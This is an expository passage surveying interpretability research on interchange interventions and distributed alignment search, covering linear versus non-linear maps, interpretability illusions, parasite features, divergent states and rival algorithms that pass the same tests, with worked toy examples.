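| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

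A linear swap adds to the base the part of the source-minus-base difference that lies in the chosen subspace. That difference is the same in both rows, so the swap changes D₂ by the same amount in each. But D₂ must go up in the first row and down in the second, so no linear swap works for both. The translation succeeds only because it can change D₂ differently in each row.

Sutter and colleagues also provide good evidence for linear maps, using networks whose algorithm they already knew. In the task, the network sees six objects and should answer "yes" if pair (3,4) matches and at least one of the pairs (1,2) and (5,6) does too. Two algorithms can check this. The "and-or" algorithm stores whether (3,4) matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does, then requires both. The "and-or-and" algorithm stores whether (1,2) and (3,4) both match and whether (3,4) and (5,6) both match, then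 requires at least one of these.

The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm, by including swaps of particular neurons in its training. They then tested both algorithms on both networks, with these results in the second layer:

| Algorithm the network was trained to follow | Its score with linear maps | The other algorithm's score with linear maps | Result with non-linear maps |
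|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| And-or | about 100% | about 65% | both perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, and non-linear maps couldn't distinguish the two. But the training had put the variables into particular groups of neurons, where a linear map can easily find them. So the experiment shows that linear maps work well when a network stores its variables linearly, but not that networks normally do so.

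One reason to expect linear storage in ordinary networks is that the next layer can easily read a direction, and there is also some evidence from experiments. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that found linear encodings, in areas including arithmetic, sentiment, syntax and factual recall. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas the eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout.

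### The case against linear maps

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences and found what they called onion representations, in which a vector's direction stores which symbol occurred and its size stores the position. Suppose the first position has size 1 and the second has size 0.1. If a and b are the directions for the symbols A and B, the network stores "A, B" as a + 0.1b and "A, A" as 1.1a. The second symbol lies along b in "A, B", but in "A, A" it lies along a, the same direction as the first symbol. No fixed subspace contains just the second symbol, so a linear swap can't replace that symbol alone.

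Curved representations are weaker as supposed counterexamples. Researchers have found language models that store the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can copy the whole plane from one input to another. These examples show that a variable may need more than one direction, which DAS already allows.

An encoding sometimes looks non-linear because we have chosen the wrong variable. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and reported that it represented the board non-linearly when they labelled each piece black or white. Nanda and colleagues later found a linear representation by labelling each piece according to whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Black pieces belong to that player on half of the turns and to the opponent on the rest, so the two labels are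 related non-linearly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the studies they list all assumed that any encoding would be linear. Sutter and colleagues see the same circularity. They feel inclined to believe in linear encoding because of the Pythia results, but say they can't justify this formally. They also point out that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

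Restricting the alignment map to linear functions is a reasonable working choice. It makes a high score harder to obtain by accident, although some directions can still produce a misleading one. But it assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, so a low score shows only that the search found no linear encoding. The network may still store and use the variable in another form.

### Simplicity and generalisation

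We could prefer the simplest map that works instead of fixing one kind of map. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map was enough even before training, one- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy during training, and a linear map came close only at the end. This is useful because it suggests that the network was computing more of the result and the map less. But we still need a rule for trading accuracy against simplicity. Researchers who use probes have the same problem, since a complicated probe can learn a concept that the network hasn't represented. They have proposed several measures of a probe's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the dispute was never settled.

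A simple map can also be misleading. The map for the circuit with D₁ and D₂ only compares two yes-or-no values, but that comparison is one of the steps we wanted to attribute to the circuit. It would help to check which parts of the algorithm the map computes, as well as how complicated the map is.

We could instead require the map to work on inputs it wasn't trained on. This rules out lookup tables, and the map for the random language model failed this test when the names were changed. But the requirement doesn't rule out every misleading map. In the hierarchical equality experiments, the test inputs were new random vectors, and flexible maps still reached over 80% on random networks. A map can learn to compare two objects, and then it works on new objects for the same reason a trained network does. The translation of the circuit even works on every possible input.

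A good test of a flexible map should include a random network of the same design, with the same kind of map, trained for the same amount of time and tested on the same new inputs. If the random network scores 98%, a score of 99% for the trained network is almost no evidence that training produced the variable, but it is much stronger evidence if the random network stays near chance, as it did with new names. This control would also help to interpret the gains from non-linear extensions of DAS in the BlackboxNLP competition.

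## High scores from directions the network does not connect

Restricting the alignment map to linear functions rules out lookup tables, but a linear swap can still succeed for the wrong reason. It may combine two directions that the network does not connect, one that varies with the input and another that changes the output. The swap itself then connects them, and the output changes as the high-level model predicts.

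### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an early version of this problem. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output using three hidden units:

```
h1 = x      h2 = 0      h3 = x
y  = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3
```

The unit h₃ carries the number to the output. The unit h₁ also stores the number, but its outgoing weight is zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it is 0 on every input but would change the output if we set it to another value.

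Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, while swapping h₁ or h₂ alone changes nothing. Now suppose we swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The source's hidden state, (5, 0, 5), has a larger component in this direction than the base's, (1, 0, 1), but only because of h₁. The swap spreads this difference equally over both units, adding 2 to each. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap therefore succeeds perfectly, even though neither h₁ nor h₂ affects the output in a normal run.

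They looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, a task in which the right answer is the name that appears only once in the sentence. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model finds that name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that means roughly "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name", and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it and copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every part of the model adds its output. Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a component that processes each word position separately, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed almost nothing to this task.

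Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in this MLP and another in the residual stream. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on its output. The researchers split the MLP direction into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and a connected part. In the residual stream, they defined the connected part as whatever the three main name-copying heads could read.

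| What they swapped | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

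Preference here means the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A fall of 100% leaves the two names equally likely on average, and a larger fall makes the model prefer the wrong one. Swapping along the MLP direction removed nearly half of the preference, but most of this effect depended on the disconnected part. Copying the MLP's whole hidden state, which includes everything along that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects.

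Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that DAS hadn't seen, but this didn't expose the problem. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's weights, works even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. A dormant pathway might also explain this. Makelov and colleagues found directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and the effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. They then showed that, in many layers, a closely related intervention does almost the same thing as ROME. ROME can still be used to change the model's answer, but its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the original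 fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the MLP result is too weak to mislead anyone. The intervention should have changed the answer for every test pair, but did so for only 4.2%. In their replication, the IIA was also about 4% in the MLP, compared with 70% in the residual stream, so they read the MLP result as a failure to find a variable.

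Wu and colleagues also distrust the measure of preference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the preference falls by half although the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues argued that a fall of about half is important because several components often contribute to one signal, and three such components could change the answer together. That is a good reason to study small effects, but I agree with Wu and colleagues that a 4% score is not enough evidence to claim to have found a variable.

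The effects on factual recall were stronger, but Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Such a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, h₃ alone is the direction (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept as genuine. Since the output weights are (0, 2, 1), the connected part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, when it should reach 5. But they didn't rescale the vector to length one, as is normal for a swap along a direction. With rescaling, the output is 5. They say in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but it reduces the loss to zero. The halfway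 direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so this example can't show whether the test works in larger networks.

Their more general point still holds despite this mistake. Different inputs move the hidden state in many directions, and there is no reason to expect later layers to read all of them. A genuine variable can therefore have a disconnected part. How much of the effect depends on that part matters more, and the two directions in GPT-2 Small differ greatly in this.

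The remaining disagreement is about how to divide a network into parts. If we rotate the first two units of the small network by 45 degrees, each stores a multiple of x, and the output becomes x − x + x. Described this way, the network has three copies of x, two of which cancel, and the swap replaces one of the cancelling copies. Wu and colleagues therefore see such effects as discoveries about how the network distributes information. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network.

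They think cancelling copies are the less likely explanation in language models. They expect to find a similar direction in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task. I find the result with random weights more persuasive. If the direction exists regardless of what the MLP has learned, finding it is not evidence of what the MLP has learned.

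*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of swapping a subspace with the effect of copying the whole hidden state. The comparison makes the MLP direction look suspect, because swapping it has an effect of 46.7%, while copying the whole state has an effect of −8%. But the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole state, and in the three-unit network the halfway direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* acknowledges that the comparison measures the size of an effect, and that a direction can have an effect of the right size without being the variable's direction.

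### Parasite features

The illusion requires one direction that affects nothing and another that normally doesn't vary. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a high score requires neither. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates two kinds of input with an unrelated direction that steers the output, and the network may use both for other purposes.

Their main example comes from grammar. In English, the verb agrees with the subject's number, so a language model needs some direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. It also needs to distinguish masculine from feminine subjects to choose between "he" and "she", but gender shouldn't affect the verb. Suppose someone proposes an algorithm that uses a singular verb for masculine subjects and a plural verb for feminine ones. It predicts "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the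 counter are".

A network whose hidden state has only two components, h = (gender, number), is enough to show how this absurd algorithm passes some of the tests. Gender is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. All the subjects are singular, so number is always −0.5, and the network outputs a plural verb only if number is above 0.

Take a masculine base, (−1, −0.5), and a feminine source, (1, −0.5), and swap along the 45-degree direction, r = (1, 1)/√2. The source has √2 more of this direction than the base, entirely because of gender. Adding √2·r to the base adds 1 to both coordinates, which gives (0, 0.5). The number coordinate is now positive, so the verb becomes plural, as the algorithm predicts. These are the results for all four pairings:

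| Base | Source | Hidden state after the swap | Network's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | feminine | (0, 0.5) | plural | plural |
| feminine | masculine | (0, −1.5) | singular | singular |
| masculine | masculine | (−1, −0.5) | singular | singular |
| feminine | feminine | (1, −0.5) | singular | plural |

If all four pairings are equally common, the IIA is 75%, compared with 50% for a swap that does nothing. The failure comes from the last row, where the base and the source have the same hidden state, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "singular". If we counted only the pairs in which gender differs, the score would be 100%.

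Copying both coordinates also reveals the problem. It turns a masculine base into (1, −0.5), the ordinary state for a feminine subject, and the verb stays singular. The same check works on the three-unit network, where copying both h₁ and h₂ leaves the output at 1. Cancelling copies would also produce this result, since replacing both keeps them equal. But in the grammar example there is no reason to think the network has cancelling copies of a rule that English doesn't have.

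### When a linear map can join two directions

In DAS, a swap measures the difference between the base and the source along some direction and then moves the base along the same direction. An invertible linear map can use one direction for reading and another for writing. When it swaps a single coordinate, the result is

h' = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base)·w

where r is the direction it reads, w is the direction it writes, and r·w = 1. In the grammar example, it can read gender alone, with r = (1, 0), and write both gender and number, with w = (1, λ). A swap from a feminine source into a masculine base then raises number by 2λ, and we can make λ as large as we like.

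Sutter and colleagues give conditions under which some value of λ works. They depend on five quantities:

- a, the margin between the two kinds of input: one kind lies above +a along the separating direction and the other below −a
- t, the steering threshold: beyond +t along the steering direction the output is of one kind, and beyond −t it is of the other
- m, the furthest that any hidden state lies from zero along the steering direction
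- g, the smallest distance between any hidden state and a steering threshold
- c, the largest difference along the separating direction between two inputs of the same kind

The two directions must not be parallel, and the theorem also requires

g / c > (m + t) / 2a

The reason is easy to see if the directions are perpendicular. Inputs of different kinds are at least 2a apart, so λ·2a must exceed m + t for the swap to move every hidden state across the threshold. Inputs of the same kind differ by at most c, so λ·c must stay below g, or swaps between them might change the output too. A suitable λ exists whenever the inequality holds. In our example, with t = 0.1, c could be as large as about 1.3, so the feminine subjects could differ considerably from one another.

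The proof doesn't establish the theorem's conclusion that the network then implements the algorithm for every pair of inputs. It shows that swaps between different kinds of input change the output correctly, and that swaps within a kind leave the output unchanged. An unchanged output is correct only if it already matched the algorithm's. Two feminine subjects meet the theorem's conditions, yet the network outputs "singular" where the algorithm outputs "plural". So the theorem needs at least one more condition, that the network agrees with the algorithm when there is no intervention.

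Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify a difference. They require a > m + t, which means that the inputs must lie further from zero along the separating direction than any hidden state does along the steering direction, with the threshold to spare. The spreads within each kind along the two directions must also add up to less than 2g. (The printed proof subtracts one direction from the other, which moves the output the wrong way, but adding them gives the intended result.)

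Our example meets these conditions, but it wouldn't if number were −1.5 for every subject. The 45-degree swap would raise it only to −0.5, and no other rotation could raise it further. The more general linear map could set λ to 1 and raise it to 0.5, which is enough. Ordinary DAS is therefore less likely to produce misleading high scores, but it still can.

### Making gender control the verb

To test this on real models, Sutter and colleagues trained two kinds of alignment map. One was an ordinary rotation, and the other also applied a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, which is far less freedom than the first theorem allows. For the grammar task, they used Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and swapped activations at the last token of the subject. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 other pairs.

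Many continuations are grammatical, so Sutter and colleagues measured how far a swap shifted the odds from the base's predicted verb towards the source's, on a logarithmic scale. The less restricted map produced a strong shift, greatest in the fourth layer. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. Results were similar in Qwen2-1.5B, where the best scores were 2.83 for the less restricted map and 2.03 for rotations, equivalent to changing the odds by factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium the best scores were 2.46 for the less restricted map and 2.53 for rotations, so a plain rotation shifted the odds by a factor of more than 12. Sutter and colleagues don't settle whether rotations had found a parasite feature in that model. But since gender shouldn't affect the verb at all, I think this result should worry anyone who relies on ordinary DAS.

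These scores are weaker evidence than a comparably high IIA would be. A swap can shift the odds without changing the preferred verb, just as it can lower the preference for a name without changing the answer. In the second row of our table, the verb is singular before and after the swap, but the swap still counts as a success on the odds measure because number falls from −0.5 to −1.5.

The measure also provides no comparison when the base and source have the same gender, because the algorithm predicts the same verb for both. Sutter and colleagues included same-gender pairs in training, but with the goal of leaving the odds unchanged. For two feminine subjects, this rewards the map for keeping the singular verb, although the algorithm predicts a plural. The experiment therefore shows that a map can make gender control the verb when gender changes, but not that Pythia-1B implements the whole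 gender algorithm, even in the loose sense.

In a second task, Llama-3.1-8B completed prompts consisting of a short review, such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by "Overall, the sentiment is". The learned map used the difference between food and entertainment to steer the answer, although only the adjectives should matter. On new nouns and adjectives, swaps between food and entertainment reviews shifted the odds by a factor of about 37. Swaps within a category, which should have little effect if the variable is faithful, still shifted them by a factor of about 4. Reporting between-category and within-category results separately gives some warning of this problem.

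### The carry variable

Finding the parasite feature does little harm, because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. Such a finding is more dangerous when the proposed algorithm is plausible. Researchers using rotations had found little sign of a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Sutter and colleagues tried their less restricted map on the same problem in Llama-3.1-8B.

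Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which requires a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Replacing the carry with its value from the source should change the answer from 91 to 81. After training on 34,400 pairs, the new map made such swaps succeed at a high rate on held-out problems, most often in layer 20. It seems to have found a carry variable that rotations had missed.

But the researchers then trained the same kind of map to make the carry add or subtract a different amount, from 1 to 9. At least 96.6% of swaps succeeded for every amount, though Llama doesn't add 7 whenever the last digits sum to more than 9. Since the method works almost as well for false hypotheses, its success with 10 is little evidence that the carry adds 10. This control is especially useful because it keeps the same network, inputs and separating direction, and changes only the output that the map is trained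 to produce.

Llama may still have a carry variable, and Sutter and colleagues note that it could take a non-linear form. The result shows only that this search would probably have succeeded whether or not the variable existed.

### Checks on geometry and removal

The less restricted map transforms only two coordinates, so the researchers could plot them on a plane. They moved randomly chosen prompts to points across the plane, ran the rest of the model from there, and recorded how its output changed. They also marked where the prompts lie without intervention.

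For addition, the problems with and without a carry formed two groups, but both lay in the region where the answer doesn't change. To raise or lower the answer by ten, the researchers had to move perpendicular to the direction that separates the groups. In the grammar task, too, gender separated the prompts along one diagonal and the verb changed along the other. In our two-number example, the masculine and feminine subjects also lie side by side in the singular region.

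Sutter and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same kind of map on a genuine variable, ordinary number agreement, where "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". In the second layer the odds score was 4.3, which means the odds shifted by a factor of about 74. Singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones, so moving from one group to the other was enough to change the verb. This comparison makes the diagnosis much more convincing because it shows that the map doesn't create perpendicular directions in every task.

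The angle alone doesn't prove that a feature is parasitic. Sutter and colleagues say that a separating direction and a steering direction can be unrelated without being perpendicular, and they admit that it is hard to define when two directions operate independently in a network. In the grammar task, we know that gender and verb number are unrelated in English. But the carry and the tens digit are related in any correct method of addition, so the diagnosis there depends much more on the plot, the control with other amounts, and the effect of removing the subspace.

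To remove it, they set the component of the residual stream that lies in the learned plane to zero and let the model continue. They compared this with removing random planes in the same layer:

| Plane removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The plane found for the carry | 98.8% |
| Random planes, average of ten | 99.12% |

Removing the learned plane caused only about three more errors per thousand problems. If Llama depended on this plane to carry the one, we would expect many more. This is good evidence that the plane isn't necessary for addition, even though swapping along it is enough to change the answer.

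The researchers caution that language models can compensate for removed parts. If Llama had a second copy of the carry elsewhere, it might normally use the first copy and still add correctly without it. A small fall in accuracy after removing a subspace therefore doesn't prove that the model never uses it. They couldn't run this check on the grammar task because Pythia-1B doesn't follow the gender rule even with nothing removed, so there was no performance to lose.

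### States the network never enters

The halfway swap in the three-unit network produced the state (3, 2, 1), although h₂ is 0 on every real input. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this side effect more generally. They call a hidden state divergent if it falls outside the network's natural distribution of states.

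Even simple swaps can produce such states. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, this happens for natural states of any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price task. In all three, the altered states differed more from the natural ones than two samples of natural states differed from each other. They stress that this divergence alone doesn't invalidate the methods or the claims based on them.

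A divergent state is harmless if the difference lies in directions that don't affect later layers, or if the state stays within a region where the network behaves in the same way. It is called pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or changes behaviour in a way that the test doesn't measure. The same state can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. A change that goes through a dormant pathway is harmless if we claim only that setting a subspace changes the model's answer, but pernicious if we claim that the model normally finds its answer this way.

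*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a principled way to tell the two cases apart, and in a real network nobody knows which swaps succeeded for the right reason. Distance from natural states, an obvious measure, can mislead in both directions. A state may be far from every natural one, but only along directions that have no effect. A parasite feature may produce a state that looks ordinary. In our example, no singular subject produces (0, 0.5), but "the students" might, since it is plural and has no particular gender. Sutter and colleagues make the same point about real models, where the steering direction is often active on other inputs.

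Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty during the search that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones. On Alpaca's price task, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. In artificial tasks, a version that applied the penalty only to the directions under test also improved results on inputs unlike the training data. They present this as a first step. Requiring altered states to be close to some natural state wouldn't be enough to exclude the gender feature. A stricter penalty could compare each altered state only with natural states that have the same value of the variable as the source. For a feminine source, these are at (1, −0.5), where the verb is singular, so moving the altered state closer to them would make the swap less able to turn the verb plural.

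## Different algorithms that pass the same test

Two different algorithms can both get perfect scores on the same test, even when the swaps use a simple alignment map and don't join unrelated directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this problem non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. Collecting more data can reduce estimation error, but if two algorithms predict the same result for every swap in a test, running more swaps of the same kind won't help us choose between them.

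### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two binary inputs, A and B, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It learned XOR, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. Hierarchical equality needs the same comparison within each pair of objects.

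The researchers searched in two directions. In one, they started from the network and looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give every right answer on their own. They found 85. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit with logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that fit the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 ways per circuit.

When the researchers started from algorithms and looked for neurons that matched them, they tried only two algorithms, both of which compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether A is 1 without B, or B is 1 without A. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, and they found 159 ways to match the algorithms to neurons.

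A network can contain several circuits that pass the same test because some of its parts are redundant. If two neurons carry the same information, we may be able to remove either one without changing any of the network's answers.

Even a single circuit can be labeled in more than one way. In another XOR network, one neuron's activation falls as the number of 1s in the input rises. If we call the neuron "on" when its activation is above −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are 1. If we raise the threshold to 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0. We can adjust the labels of later neurons to fit either choice.

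An algorithm can also fit in more than one place. In the same network, either of two first-layer neurons could serve as the variable "at least one input is 1".

We can see how two different algorithms could both pass by checking a network by hand. The network answers "different" if y is above 0.

```
layer 1:   p = ReLU(A - B)    q = ReLU(B - A)    r = ReLU(A + B - 1)
layer 2:   s = ReLU(p + q + r)    t = ReLU(1 - r)
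output:    y = ReLU(s + t - 1)
```

| A, B | p | q | r | s | t | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second layer, s is 1 if at least one input is 1, and t is 1 unless both are. The output is above 0 only when s and t are both 1, so every swap of s or t has the effect that the first algorithm predicts. In the first layer, p stands for "A without B" and q for "B without A". Because r subtracts from t whatever it adds to s, y is always p + q. Every swap of p or q therefore has the effect that the second algorithm predicts.

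Méloux and colleagues counted more than 45,000 explanations of their first network. All but 159 come from the search that started with circuits, which used no swaps, so the total makes interchange interventions look worse than they are. In the other XOR network, the researchers tested 56 formulas and only four passed. All four use the comparisons "at least one" and "both". Two of them are the same formula with negated labels, and the other two repeat an earlier check. So the swaps narrowed down what this network compares, even though two inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source.

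Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical operations at once lowered the number of matches, up to about four operations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

Nobody can search a large network exhaustively. In a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone, but this count doesn't measure how many algorithms would pass a swap test there. They accept that large language models may behave differently from their small networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should have to show that it does.

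The search for XOR algorithms found more than one that passed, even though it matched variables only to groups of neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations. Too much freedom in the alignment map therefore can't explain these results.

### Sixty-four explanations of the same images

Rival algorithms matter most when they predict different behaviour in cases nobody has observed. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, built a task in which they could count the rivals. Each image contains three handwritten digits in red or green ink, and a digit is "large" if it is 5 or more. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right if it is large. The task is to determine whether the selected digit is large. With a 7 as the pointer, a 2 on the left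 and a 9 on the right, the answer is "yes".

The networks process each digit separately and reduce it to a single unit that is either on or off. They then compute the answer from the three units. So there is no need to search for the variables, and the only question is what turns each unit on. An auditor has to answer it from images in which every large digit is red and every small digit is green. Four rules are possible:

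| The unit responds to | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | off | off | on | on |
| Colour | off | on | off | on |
| Large and red | off | off | off | on |
| Large or red | off | on | on | on |

The four rules for each digit differ only in the two middle columns, which the auditor never sees. Choosing one rule for each of the three digits gives 64 candidate high-level models, all of which fit every observed image.

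Five of the networks had trained only on images of this kind and had learned to use colour. They answered 100% of new images of this kind correctly, so the intended model, in which every unit responds to size, appeared to describe them perfectly. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited the images by changing a digit's ink or replacing it with a digit of the other size. With at most two such changes, the intended model mispredicted the network's answer 52% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip.

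The researchers also proved a limit for any auditor who only observes. When two candidates predict different answers for an edit, the model the auditor reports can match at most one of them. Across all the edits where the two candidates differ, the reported model must therefore be wrong at least half the time for one candidate or the other. The two candidates that differ most disagree on about 72% of the edits, so the auditor's worst-case error is at least 36%. An auditor might happen to report the right model, but more images of the same kind can't show whether they have.

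More varied training images can help. The researchers also trained ordinary image classifiers on 60,000 images. When ink colour always matched size, the classifiers disagreed with the size rule on 50% of single edits. This fell to about 3% when one digit in ten had randomly coloured ink in one version of the experiment, or the wrong colour in another.

### Eliminating candidates

An auditor who can intervene can create informative cases instead of waiting for them. For example, the auditor can take the image with a red 7 as the pointer, a green 2 on the left and a red 9 on the right, and change the 7 to green. If the pointer's unit responds to size, or to "large or red", it stays on and selects the 9, so the answer is still "yes". Under the other two rules, it turns off and selects the 2, so the answer becomes "no". Either answer eliminates 32 of the 64 candidates. Replacing the 7 with a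 red 3 then separates the two remaining rules for the pointer.

To learn about the 2, the auditor has to edit the pointer as well, because the network otherwise doesn't use the left digit. Some candidate algorithms therefore differ only on edits that change two things at once.

Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure that repeats this step. It looks for the smallest intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, runs it on the network, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong answer. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on every intervention up to a chosen size. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer eliminates no more than half of the candidates, so separating 64 takes at least six interventions. When each intervention could edit up to two things, the procedure never needed more than six. On a larger version of the task with 4,096 candidates, it needed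 about 12.

If the true model is among the candidates, any candidates not ruled out must correctly predict the network's behavior on every intervention within the limit. The researchers ran all of those interventions and found no exceptions in 53,496 runs.

The guarantee fails if the true model isn't on the list. The researchers showed this by building ten networks in which the pointer's unit encodes the pointer's size but doesn't affect the output. The output instead depends on the pointer through a separate path that responds to colour. When the auditor could only edit images, the procedure correctly predicted these networks' behaviour but gave the wrong account of the pointer's unit.

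Interchange interventions on the units could have revealed the separate path, since swapping the pointer's unit does not change the answer. But the procedure only tests points on which the candidates differ, and all 64 predict that this swap affects which digit the network selects, so it never tested that prediction. When it swapped the pointer's unit for other reasons, it wrongly treated the unchanged answers as evidence about the other digits. With a limit of two changes, every run ended in agreement, but the remaining candidates were always wrong.

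Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed the mistake in 93% of these cases, so it is worth adding some random checks to any test that targets known rivals.

These networks were unusually easy to audit because each variable had its own unit. As Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, auditing a network that spreads its variables over many neurons would first require a learned alignment. The list of rivals would then have to cover both what each variable represents and where it is in the network.

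### Choosing pairs with the rivals in mind

The same approach improves an ordinary swap test. Before choosing any pairs, researchers can list the other variables that a site might plausibly hold and work out what each one predicts. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives another example of adding x, y and z, with (4, 2, 8) as the base and (3, 9, 7) as the source. If the site holds x + y, the network should output 12 + 8 = 20 after the swap. (The paper's answer is 19, because it adds 3 and 9 to get 11.)

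As in the earlier addition example, a site with y + z would give the same output. If we change the last number of the source from 7 to 5, all eight possibilities become distinguishable:

| What the site holds | Output with source (3, 9, 7) | Output with source (3, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the numbers | 14 | 14 |
| x | 13 | 13 |
| y | 21 | 21 |
| z | 13 | 11 |
| x + y | 20 | 20 |
| x + z | 12 | 10 |
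| y + z | 20 | 18 |
| x + y + z | 19 | 17 |

In a yes-or-no task, a single pair can only divide the rivals into two groups, so we need several pairs. For hierarchical equality, suppose a site might hold same(1,2), the identity of the first object, or the final answer. Two pairs are enough:

| Base | Source | If it holds same(1,2) | If it holds the first object | If it holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
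| A, A, B, B | C, C, D, E | yes | no | no |
| A, B, C, D | E, F, G, G | yes | yes | no |

A large random sample will usually include pairs like these, but they may be too few to affect the average much. It is more informative to report the score separately for the pairs on which the most plausible rival algorithm predicts a different answer.

### Comparing two networks directly

These methods all need a list of algorithms, and researchers have no systematic way to write one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying it.

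Some researchers treat a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show that a network follows that algorithm. A network that follows an algorithm should match it, but so many algorithms can match the same network that a match doesn't establish which one the network follows.

Sun and Toneva define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they approximate the set by altering components of a network that don't affect its performance on the task, which should give new networks that follow the same algorithm. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's hidden states into another's.

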